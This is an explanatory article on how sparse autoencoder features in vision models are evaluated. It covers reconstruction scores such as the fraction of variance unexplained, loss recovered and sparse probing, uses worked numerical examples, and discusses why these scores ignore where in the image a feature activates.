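# How sparse autoencoder features are scored, and why the standard scores ignore where a feature activates

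## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and where it activates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that helps people interpret the internals of a larger one. It takes a list of numbers from inside the larger network and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item stands for one thing a person could name, such as grass, a dog's nose or the colour blue. They developed the method mainly on language models and later applied it to vision models. In a vision model, each dictionary item activates at particular places in the picture, and a full description of the item should include those places.

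### From neurons to features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Its state at any layer is an activation vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The pretrained network that produces these vectors is called the backbone. The obvious way to interpret an activation vector is to treat each number as a neuron and look for the inputs that make it large.

Interpreting a model by its individual neurons works badly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models (2025)* describes neurons in CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, that fire for objects as unrelated as cellphones and rulers. A neuron with several meanings is called polysemantic, and an observer cannot tell from a large value which meaning applies.

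The usual explanation is called superposition. A model can use far more concepts than its activation vectors have entries, so it gives each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for very many that are nearly perpendicular. Each neuron then responds a little to many of these directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every concept, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. An SAE needs an activation vector to be roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions. That is also an approximation, and the survey lists known cases where it fails.

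### The code, the dictionary and the loss

Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ entries. The SAE's encoder turns it into a longer vector $z$, the sparse code, with $m$ entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then uses the code to build an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder is easier to understand written out as a sum, with $w_j$ for the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$:

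$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, w_j$$

The columns $w_j$ are the dictionary. A feature is one entry of the code together with its column: $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $w_j$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where $S$ penalises codes with too much in them and $\lambda$ sets the price. The two parts pull against each other, since a code with more active features can nearly always reconstruct $x$ better. The number of active features per vector, averaged over many vectors, is L0.

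SAE designs differ mostly in how they keep L0 low. The ReLU version sets negative entries to zero and penalises the sum of the rest, $S(z) = \lVert z \rVert_1$. The TopK version, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest entries for each vector and zeroes the others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ vectors, so one vector may use more than $k$ features and another fewer.

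The ReLU version penalises the sum of the active values because counting active features directly would give training no useful gradient. But this penalty pushes every active value towards zero, including those that ought to be large. The SAE can also lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking all its code values and lengthening the dictionary columns to compensate, so designers fix every column at length one. TopK needs no such penalty, but it uses the same number of features for a simple vector as for a complex one. When Bussmann and colleagues let that number vary between inputs on a small language model, some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80.

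### From a code to an activation map

The vision models that SAE researchers study are mostly vision transformers, which first divide an image into a grid of square patches and give each patch its own activation vector. A common choice is the ViT-B/14 version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. The "14" is the width of a patch in pixels. *Beyond SAEs (2026)* reports that this version has 12 transformer blocks, vectors of 768 numbers and about 86 million parameters.

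This model divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which form a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. At any layer, it represents the photograph as a table with one row per patch and 768 columns. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 3,072 features on these rows, taken from the model's last layer. The encoder processes one row at a time and produces a second table, 256 patches by 3,072 features, which can be read in two ways.

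Each row of the table shows which features are active at one patch. With TopK and a budget of 16, which Mencattini and colleagues chose for their main comparisons, a row has at most 16 nonzero entries. The whole table has at most 4,096 nonzero entries among its 786,432 cells, or about 0.5%.

Each column of the table gives one feature's values at all 256 patches. Arranging these values in the original 16 by 16 grid produces the feature's activation map, a coarse picture that is bright where the feature is active and dark elsewhere. The budget allows about four active patches for every three features, and a feature for grass can be active at dozens, so many of the 3,072 maps are blank for any one photograph. The same method works for a geographic map if every pixel has its own activation vector.

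People who use SAEs on images rely heavily on these maps. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, illustrate what a feature means by highlighting the patches where it fires. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, use the map as a soft segmentation mask. They multiply each patch of the photograph by the feature's value there, leaving only the dog or the yellow flowers visible, for example.

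By the later layers, attention (the operation through which patches exchange information) has mixed content from all over the image into every patch's vector. The activation map therefore shows which patches' vectors contain the feature's direction, but the pixels that put it there may be elsewhere in the image.

### Features without a map

Some vision SAEs don't produce activation maps. Many vision transformers have one extra vector alongside the patch vectors, called the class token or CLS, which belongs to no patch and summarizes the whole image. An SAE trained on this vector produces one code per image. Its features can still be good, perhaps representing "street" or "kitchen", but they have no location in the image.

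Most of the experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* use SAEs trained on whole-image vectors, and only the steering tests use patch vectors. *From Activation to Intervention (2026)* trains both kinds of SAE on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Each image provides 256 vectors for the patch SAE and one for the CLS SAE. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) also train both kinds, then learn a sparse matrix that can link a whole-image feature for a street scene to patch features for cars and road.

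That matrix contains pooled values rather than the maps themselves, with each patch feature's activations over the whole grid condensed into one number. Pooling is common even where maps are available. To rank features for an image, Lim and colleagues count the patches at which each feature exceeds a small threshold. A feature that exceeds it at twelve patches scores twelve, whether those patches form a dog's face or are scattered across the image. Scoring a patch SAE on pooled values therefore treats it as a whole-image SAE.

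### Three questions about place

"Where does this feature activate?" is really several questions, and a feature can do well on one of them and badly on another.

**Arrangement** is how the active patches lie relative to one another. If a feature is active at 60 patches in a photograph of a lawn, those patches might form one solid block or be scattered across the picture. Real maps often fall in between. Mencattini and colleagues describe maps from standard SAEs with holes inside the object they should cover, where neighbouring patches of one region activate different features.

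**Overlap** is how much the active patches coincide with what the feature is supposed to represent. Benou and Riklin Raviv give the example of a feature that activates on licence plates. A naming method that compares the feature with whole images may well label it "car", because every image that activates it contains a car. The label doesn't describe the active patches, but detecting this mistake requires comparing them with the outline of the car or the plate.

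A feature's **absolute position** is where in the frame it activates, regardless of what the image shows there. For example, a feature might activate along the top edge of every photograph, whether that edge shows sky or a ceiling.

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) found features like that in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. They trained SAEs on an early layer of each of four vision transformers that add a learned position vector to each patch at the input. For each feature, they divided its mean activation in its most active row by its mean activation over the whole grid, and did the same for columns. A feature spread evenly over the grid scores 1, and a feature confined to a single row of their 14 by 14 grid would score 14. In one model, they found 20 such features out of 3,840, ten for rows and ten for columns. In each group of ten, nine features covered a band one or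 two patches wide, and the bands tiled the grid in order.

The model depends on these features, too. With all 20 set to zero, a simple classifier could recover a patch's exact position only 22.9% of the time, compared with 99.1% when 20 random features were removed instead. In the four models, swapping the positional features between patches without changing the image cut classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. So a feature that activates in one strip of the frame regardless of the image's content may accurately represent something the backbone computes, and is not evidence that the SAE is broken. Mannes and colleagues found no such features in models that encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention step.

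A thought experiment distinguishes arrangement, overlap and absolute position. Shifting a photograph's contents and the feature's map together three patches to the left changes only absolute position. Shifting the map alone also changes overlap. Scattering the map's values at random over the grid changes all three.

The standard training loss above is a sum over single vectors, with no term for a patch's neighbours or its place on the grid. Researchers usually shuffle the patches before passing them to the SAE, and *From Activation to Intervention* does this specifically to weaken correlations that come from location. The finished maps still often follow the outlines of objects, but this order comes from the backbone's vectors and how the dictionary happens to divide them up.

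### Why quality is judged by proxies

Ideally, we would grade an SAE by comparing its features with the concepts the backbone actually uses, but nobody has a list of those concepts for a backbone such as DINOv2. Mencattini and colleagues can make this comparison on artificial data, because they generate 16 by 16 grids of vectors from a dictionary they wrote themselves and can check directly how much of it an SAE recovers.

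Nor can one simply trust a well-trained SAE to have found the right answer. Suppose the backbone's vectors really do come from some true dictionary $D^*$ and true sparse codes $z^*$, with a little noise:

$$x = D^* z^* + \varepsilon$$

If the true directions are close to perpendicular, classical results show that dictionary learning can recover them, up to their order and scale. If many of them are similar, different sparse combinations can add up to the same $x$, and we cannot tell from the data alone which is correct. Barez and colleagues think this second case is likely unavoidable in large language models. They also report that SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, which makes it unlikely that each run found the one true dictionary.

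Human labels only partly fill the gap. An annotator can outline the grass in a photograph, but the outline records what a person sees, and a model may use concepts that have no human name.

So researchers use measurable proxies that they hope will track the quantity they cannot measure, but these proxies can mislead. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs on language models, that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory give every input its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing. They tested more than 200 real SAEs and found a milder form of this problem, in which gains on the usual proxies did not reliably carry over to practical tasks.

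The usual proxies for vision SAEs are the fraction of variance unexplained, which measures reconstruction; sparse probing, which measures the detection of known concepts; and monosemanticity scores, which measure how close a feature comes to having a single meaning. The first question is whether any of these, in its standard form, changes when a feature's activations move to other places in the image. If none does, the next question is whether the spatial measures proposed since 2025 capture a real property of the SAE that the standard scores miss.

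## Measuring reconstruction: the fraction of variance unexplained

SAE training minimises a reconstruction error, so an obvious score is that error measured on activations held back from training. The raw error is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the backbone's activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes this dependence by dividing the error by the total variance of the activations.

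### The calculation

A researcher runs the backbone on held-out images and collects $n$ activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one per patch. The SAE turns each vector into a reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean of the activation vectors,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

The denominator is the error from reconstructing every patch as the mean. An FVU of 0 is therefore a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than using the mean. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes that the score can exceed 1 if the SAE does worse than the mean.

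Many papers report R² or explained variance instead of FVU. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the relation as explained variance = 1 − FVU. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an explained variance of 0.9978 for patches of aircraft photographs, which is an FVU of 0.0022. That paper prefers explained variance to mean squared error because mean squared error depends on scale. Multiplying every activation and its reconstruction by 10 multiplies the mean squared error by 100 but does not change the FVU.

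### Four patches

Suppose an image has four patches with activation vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an SAE reconstructs the first number in each vector perfectly but sets the second to zero.

The mean of the four vectors is (0, 0), so the denominator is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20. The first two patches have no error and the last two have an error of 1 each, so the numerator is 2. The FVU is 2/20 = 0.10, which a paper would report as 90% of the variance explained.

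But the SAE has lost two of the four patches entirely. It reconstructs both (0, 1) and (0, −1) as (0, 0), which is also the mean. If the backbone used the second number to distinguish grass from water, that distinction is gone from half of the image. The FVU is still low because the other two vectors are three times as long, and squaring makes each of them count nine times as much. The calculation also doesn't use the patches' positions.

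### One reconstruction, several scores

Papers don't all compute the score in the same way, and the choices matter. Here is the same reconstruction of the same four patches under different conventions:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| FVU over all patches and both coordinates | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| FVU for each coordinate, then averaged | (0/18 + 2/2)/2 = 0.50 |
| FVU for each batch, then averaged; each batch has one long and one short vector | (1/5 + 1/5)/2 = 0.20 |
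| FVU for each batch, then averaged; one batch has both long vectors, the other both short ones | (0/18 + 2/2)/2 = 0.50 |

Averaging over coordinates gives each coordinate the same weight, however little it varies. Averaging over batches raises the FVU, because patches usually vary less around the mean of their own batch than around the mean of the whole dataset, which makes the denominators smaller. The increase is largest when a batch contains patches from only a few images. Large shuffled batches give an FVU close to that of the whole dataset, unless a few rare and very long vectors appear in some batches and not in others.

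*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses another variant, which replaces the squared error with the variance of the error and so ignores any error that is the same for every patch. If an SAE reconstructed the four patches perfectly except for adding 1 to the second coordinate of each patch, the ordinary FVU would be 4/20 = 0.20, but the variance of the error would be 0 and the explained variance would be 1.

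Papers often report cosine similarity alongside FVU. It measures the angle between a vector and its reconstruction, averaged over patches, so a short vector counts as much as a long one. In the example it is 1 for the first two patches, and it averages 0.50 if we count the cosine with a zero vector as 0. But it ignores length, so an SAE that shrank every vector by a fifth would still have a perfect cosine similarity, while its FVU would be 0.04 if the mean were zero. Since sparsity penalties do shrink code values, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) measures shrinkage separately, as the rescaling factor that would minimise the reconstructions' error.

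### A few patches can supply most of the variance

Real vision backbones produce much longer vectors than those in the example. Vision transformers reuse some background patches for internal computation, and the activation vectors there become very long. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that the longest patch vector at one layer of DINOv2 was 57 times the median length. Such a patch counts about as much in the FVU as 3,000 ordinary ones.

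The first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, accounted for 96.2% of the variance of these patches. An SAE with 6,144 features and an L0 of 32 had an FVU of 0.013. When Delisle and Tan left the first principal component out of the calculation, the same SAE had an FVU of 0.343, meaning that it failed to explain about a third of the remaining variance.

The gap follows from simple arithmetic. If the dominant direction has a share $w$ of the variance, then

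$$\text{FVU} = w \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero and $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \text{FVU}/(1-w)$. In the four-patch example, $w$ is 0.9, so $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is 0.10/0.1 = 1, which means the SAE explains none of the variance outside the dominant direction. For DINOv2, the factor $1/(1-w)$ is about 26. The worst case Delisle and Tan found was in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

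This makes it risky to compare FVUs between backbones. One version of DINOv2 has registers, extra tokens where the model can keep intermediate results instead of using background patches. In that version the dominant direction had only 4% of the variance, and the same kind of SAE had an FVU of 0.428. By FVU alone, this SAE is 33 times worse than the one for the version without registers, but outside the dominant direction its error was 0.44 against 0.34. Delisle and Tan used only 640 images for this experiment, so I would not rely on the exact values, but the formula does not depend on them.

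*Beyond Semantics* reports FVU separately for outlier patches in 12 vision backbones, and in all 12 the SAE reconstructed the outliers better than the patches as a whole. For the base-sized DINOv2, the FVU was 0.001 on outliers and 0.039 overall. FVU and cosine similarity can rank SAEs differently. This DINOv2 SAE has a much better FVU than the one for the small version of DeiT3, another vision transformer (0.039 against 0.123), but a worse cosine similarity (0.911 against 0.941). This is probably because outliers account for most of DINOv2's variance and cosine similarity gives them no extra weight.

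A reported FVU therefore means little unless the report says which tokens were included. Delisle and Tan scored one published SAE for the language model Pythia-160M and found an FVU of 0.024 on texts of 128 tokens and 0.119 on texts of about 2,000. Outliers in language models tend to sit at the start of a text, so they make up a larger share of the tokens in short texts. The error outside the dominant direction hardly changed (0.194 on the short texts and 0.178 on the long ones). For vision models, the equivalent choices are whether to include the class token, the registers and the outlier patches.

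Leaving the outliers out of training can instead raise the FVU. The SAEs in Qwen Scope, a public set, were trained this way, and one of them has an FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, slightly worse than returning the mean. When the longest 0.8% of the vectors are excluded from the score, its FVU is 0.24. Both values are correct, but the second is more useful to anyone interested in the content of ordinary patches, as is the FVU outside the dominant direction.

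### Why L0 has to match

FVU nearly always falls as L0 rises. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of a CLIP model. The image-patch SAEs explain 99% of the variance at layers 9 and 11, but only 72% at layer 10. The SAEs for layers 9 and 11 use more than 800 features per patch, while the one for layer 10 uses 89, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that layer 10 is unusually complicated.

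Dictionary size also matters. Among the public Gemma Scope SAEs for a small Gemma 2 language model, Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 0.245 for one with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 42. Roughly doubling L0 lowered the FVU to 0.206. Quadrupling the dictionary instead, while keeping L0 near 40, lowered it to 0.213.

One way to compare SAEs fairly is to fix L0 in advance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses TopK with a budget of 64 for every SAE. Another way is to train each design at several sparsities and compare whole curves. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this for four vision backbones in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200, so that an apparent improvement isn't just a difference in sparsity.

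Changing an SAE's budget after training is not a substitute for training it at that budget. Costa and colleagues found that TopK SAEs often reconstruct worse when they use many more features per input than they did in training, because their decoders have specialised in sums of exactly $k$ features.

A reconstruction score can also improve because a method uses numbers that the comparison doesn't count. Delisle and Tan handle outliers by storing each vector's component along the dominant direction as one extra number, outside the SAE, and training the SAE on the remainder. When that number was counted as one of the 64 allowed, 68% to 80% of the improvement outside the dominant direction remained on three language models, so some of the apparent gain had come from the extra number.

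### Reconstruction error and the model's own loss

Another way to test a reconstruction is to put it back into the backbone in place of the original activations, run the remaining layers and see how much worse the model does its job. Karvonen and colleagues give the usual score, loss recovered, as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. A score of 1 (or 100%) means that the substitution did no harm.

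FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, while loss recovered depends on how much the later layers use that direction, and the two can differ greatly. Delisle and Tan whitened the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B before training an SAE, rescaling them so that all directions varied by more similar amounts. The FVU in the original units worsened to 2.4 times its previous value, yet the model's loss with the reconstruction in place improved from 2.505 to 2.465. Whitening GPT-2's activations made both numbers worse, so the improvement in loss isn't general.

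Loss recovered can exaggerate small improvements. One of Joseph and colleagues' CLIP SAEs explained 89.7% of the variance and recovered 136% of the loss, meaning the model did slightly better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. They suggest that the SAE may be removing noise. But setting these activations to zero raised the loss only from 6.762 to 6.768, and the score divides by that difference of 0.006, so a tiny improvement becomes a large percentage. Loss recovered also requires a task on which to measure the loss, and for a backbone trained without labels the researcher has to choose one.

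### The case for FVU

FVU is still a useful score. It doesn't require labels, a list of concepts, or a human or language model as a judge. It works on any backbone, including those whose activations represent things nobody has annotated, and its endpoints have a clear meaning. A very high FVU is also informative, because the features cannot account for activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

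Reconstruction error was also the most stable metric in an audit of SAE benchmarks. In Delisle and Tan's DINOv2 experiment, three SAEs with different random starting points had an average FVU of 0.0131, with a standard deviation of 0.0001.

Yet only 29% of the features in one of these SAEs had a close match in another, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.7 between dictionary directions. So FVU is steady partly because it depends little on which dictionary a training run finds. On artificial data, where the true features are known, an SAE can explain most of the variance but recover few of them.

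### Why the best reconstruction can mix concepts

One might still hope that pushing FVU down at a fixed L0 would gradually lead to the right dictionary. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that it can lead away from it. They borrow two terms from the theory of data compression: the rate is L0, and the distortion is the mean squared error. To these they add polysemanticity, which they can define only by assuming that the true concept directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are known. For an SAE with dictionary directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$, it is

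$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(w_j, v_\ell)\right).$$

A feature that points along a single concept adds 0 to the sum, and a feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts adds 0.5.

A small example, similar to theirs, shows why mixing concepts in one feature can lower reconstruction error. Suppose there are three concepts, brown, fur and sky, represented by perpendicular unit vectors, and that a patch's activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts it shows. Brown fur appears in 40% of patches, fur of another colour in 10%, sky in 30%, and none of the three in the remaining 20%. The SAE can learn only two features.

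If each feature must stand for one concept, the best choice is one feature for brown and one for fur. The SAE then misses the sky, giving a mean squared error of 0.30 and an L0 of 0.9. If instead one feature stands for "brown fur", pointing along the sum of the brown and fur directions, and the other stands for sky, the SAE fails only on fur of another colour. Its error is 0.10 and its L0 is 0.7. Since the total variance here is 0.70, the FVU drops from 0.43 to 0.14, so the SAE with the mixed feature scores better on both reconstruction and sparsity.

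A bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily help. An SAE with three features can give each concept its own feature and reconstruct every patch perfectly, but only if two features can be active on a patch of brown fur. If only one feature can be active per patch, the SAE must leave out either the brown or the fur, and its error is 0.40. Under the same limit, a dictionary of "brown fur", "fur" and "sky" has no error.

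Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello explain the general pattern in a simplified setting. When every feature stands for one concept, the rate and the distortion add up to the average number of concepts per input, because each concept present adds either one active feature or one unit of error. A mixed feature covers two concepts with one activation, which lowers the error when the two appear together often enough. In the example, replacing the fur feature with one for brown fur, while keeping the sky feature, lowers the error whenever patches with brown fur outnumber patches with other fur. Concepts can occur together often without being correlated, and the paper gives a case with zero correlation in which merging still lowers the error.

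The paper's most general theorem needs no special assumptions, so it applies to real SAEs, but it is weak. It shows only that requiring purer features can never improve the best achievable sparsity or reconstruction, which is true of any extra requirement. The claim that purity actually makes them worse depends on a simplified setting, where concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent. In an experiment with 20 concepts in six dimensions, which cannot all be perpendicular, penalising polysemanticity still worsened the tradeoff between L0 and error. The size of this effect for a real backbone remains unknown. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless cite the tradeoff as one of two reasons why SAEs break up visual concepts, since pieces of a concept may reconstruct better than the whole.

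The tradeoff also suggests a test for other scores. If one SAE is at least as good as another on both L0 and error, and better on one of them, a faithful measure of polysemanticity should not rate its features as purer. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello applied this test to the scores that Karvonen and colleagues had published for SAEs on a Gemma language model. For TopK SAEs, a score based on a language model's explanations of features failed in 89% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Sparse probing did best, failing in 35%, but for ReLU SAEs it failed in 71%. I think the test is stricter than the theory justifies. The theorem concerns the purest SAE possible at a given sparsity and error, but these SAEs were trained only to reconstruct sparsely, so their purity could differ from that limit. A failure may therefore reflect the SAEs in the sample as well as the score.

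## Measuring whether a few features detect a known concept: sparse probing

FVU measures how well an SAE preserves the backbone's activations, but an SAE can preserve them almost completely with features that mix several concepts. Sparse probing tests the features more directly. A researcher chooses a concept that people can label, such as "this image contains a dog", and finds the few features that best separate images with a dog from images without one. The researcher then measures how well a simple classifier detects dogs from those features alone.

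### The procedure

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations. A sparse probe may use only $k$ of them. Applied to an SAE on a language model, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts that show the concept (positives) and texts that don't (negatives), and set some of each aside for testing.
2. Run the backbone on each text and encode every token's activation vector with the SAE. A text of $T$ tokens produces $T$ codes, so pool them into one number per feature, usually the mean: $s_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} z_{t,j}$.
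3. For each feature, subtract its average pooled value on the training negatives from its average on the training positives. Keep the $k$ features with the largest absolute difference.
4. Fit a logistic classifier to those $k$ values. It estimates the probability that a text is positive as $1/(1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j s_j)})$, where training sets the weights $w_j$ and the offset $b$.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the test texts.

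The third step ranks features by mean difference as a shortcut, because finding the best five among 3,072 by brute force would mean comparing more than two quadrillion subsets. However, this ranking favours features with large values. Suppose one feature has the value 10 on 30% of the positive examples, another has the value 1 on all of them, and both are zero on all the negative ones. Their mean differences are 3 and 1, so a probe with $k=1$ uses the first feature and reaches an accuracy of 0.65 on balanced data, although the second would have reached 1.00.

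### From neurons to SAEBench and sae-probes

Before sparse probing was used on SAEs, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied it to individual neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They studied seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and probed for more than 100 properties, such as whether a text is in French or a word is a verb, with values of $k$ from 256 down to 1. They compared several ways to choose the neurons, including an exact search for small $k$, and found that the mean difference did about as well as more complicated methods.

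They also described two problems that SAE probing has inherited. The first is the choice of negatives. If the positives are names of politicians and the negatives are names of other people, a neuron for politics in general will score as well as a neuron for politicians. If the negatives are random words, a neuron for people will score as well too. The second is pooling. When activations are averaged over a whole French passage, a probe can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns.

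*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* later used sparse probes to evaluate SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues included them in SAEBench. They built 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets: biographies labelled by profession, Amazon reviews by product and sentiment, European Parliament proceedings by language, GitHub files by programming language, and news articles by topic. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. SAEBench averages each feature's activation over all non-padding tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also tried taking the maximum, which gave slightly lower accuracy. They report results for $k$ of 1, 2 and 5 and base most of their analysis on $k=1$.

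Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled a much larger collection of 113 datasets. In their main experiments they read the code at the last token, where the backbone could gather information from the whole text, instead of pooling. They also penalised large weights in the classifier and chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, testing several strengths on parts of the training data. Their study is the basis of sae-probes, a second version of sparse probing that the SAEBench maintainers added after publication.

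Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes detect concepts better than simpler methods do. The SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised the SAE probes' win rate to 19.6% against baselines that used only the last token. The win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from several tokens.

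The sparse-probing score is useful for finding out whether the SAE has gathered a concept into a few features that a person could inspect. A good score is not a reason to use the SAE as a detector, because the encoder can't add information that the activations lack, and it usually loses some.

A feature may match the labels for a reason unrelated to the concept. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the task is to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. They found a feature with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that a random positive example outscores a random negative one 82% of the time. The feature fired mainly on full stops. It scored well because the probe read the last token, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

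### Probing on images

For an SAE trained on patches, the researcher encodes every patch of an image and pools each feature's activations across the patches. The remaining steps are the same as for text. An SAE trained on the class token needs no pooling.

The choice between mean and maximum matters more for images than the small difference in SAEBench suggests. Suppose a licence-plate feature has the value 4 at three patches and a road feature has the value 0.5 at 100 patches, in a grid of 256. The licence-plate feature has the lower mean (0.05 against 0.20) but the higher maximum (4 against 0.5). When the probe selects its $k$ features, mean pooling therefore tends to favour those for large regions, and maximum pooling those for small, distinctive objects. Neither the mean nor the maximum changes if the active patches move elsewhere in the image.

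SAEBench covers only language models. The closest large study on images, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025), trained SAEs on the class token of DINOv2 and CLIP. Its linear classifiers used all of the SAE's features at once, so unlike sparse probes, they don't show how many features each class needs. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the classifier on DINOv2's SAE features was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 83.2% for one on the original activations. On paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects, the SAE classifier was less accurate than the other, at 66.3% compared with 75.2%. The SAE therefore preserved most of the class information, and made it slightly easier to use in ordinary photographs.

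### A worked example with one feature

Take 100 test images with a dog and 100 without. The probe has selected one feature, which fires on 80 of the dog images and 10 of the others. If the classifier predicts "dog" whenever the feature fires, it is right on 80 positives and 90 negatives:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{80 + 90}{200} = 0.85.$$

Precision and recall help to interpret this number. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that are on dogs, 80/90 or 0.89. Recall is the share of dogs on which it fires, 0.80. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high recall with low precision may indicate a more general feature, perhaps for animals, or one with several meanings. High precision with low recall may indicate a more specific feature, such as one for puppies.

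Precision depends on how common the concept is, and a balanced test set makes most concepts look more common than they are. Suppose one photograph in 100 shows a dog. Among 10,000 photographs, the same feature fires on 80 of the 100 with dogs and 990 of the 9,900 without. Only about 7% of its activations are on dogs, and someone browsing them would not call it a dog feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron like this. It detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section titles.

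The classifier can also hide activations that a person would see. With $k=1$, it is a cut-off on the feature's value. If the feature has a value of 3 on dogs and 0.2 on 60 of the images without dogs, training can place the cut-off between these values, and the accuracy stays at 0.85. The feature's activation maps would still show faint patches in those 60 images.

### One feature or five

A high score at $k=1$ means that one feature alone separates the positives from the negatives. At $k=5$, the classifier can combine five features, so a high score means only that a small group of features together separates them. The difference between the two scores is often more informative than either score, but it has several possible causes.

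One cause is feature splitting. As a dictionary grows, a general feature may split into several specific ones. Suppose a larger SAE replaces the dog feature with one for long-haired dogs and one for short-haired dogs, each firing on 40 of the positives and 5 of the negatives, with no overlap. A probe with one of these features has an accuracy of (40 + 95)/200, or 0.675, and a probe with both returns to 0.85. The SAE's score at $k=1$ has fallen by 0.175, although it detects dogs as well as before and the finer features may be more useful.

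A gap between $k=1$ and larger values can also arise if the concept is a combination of others. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female footballers, which a model could represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. The features could also each have several unrelated meanings, so that only their sum identifies the concept. Checking which features are active together helps distinguish these cases. Split features tend to be active one at a time, with a single feature for any given dog, while the parts of a combination are all active at once.

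Absorption is a more troublesome cause. It can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "dalmatian" implies "dog". An SAE with separate features for the two would activate both on every dalmatian. Adding the dog direction to the dalmatian feature lets the dog feature stay inactive on dalmatians, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The dog feature then detects "dog, except dalmatians". Karvonen and colleagues describe this in a language model, where a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and fail on an arbitrary 5% that other features have absorbed. In an image, the dog feature's activation map would have a gap wherever there was a dalmatian.

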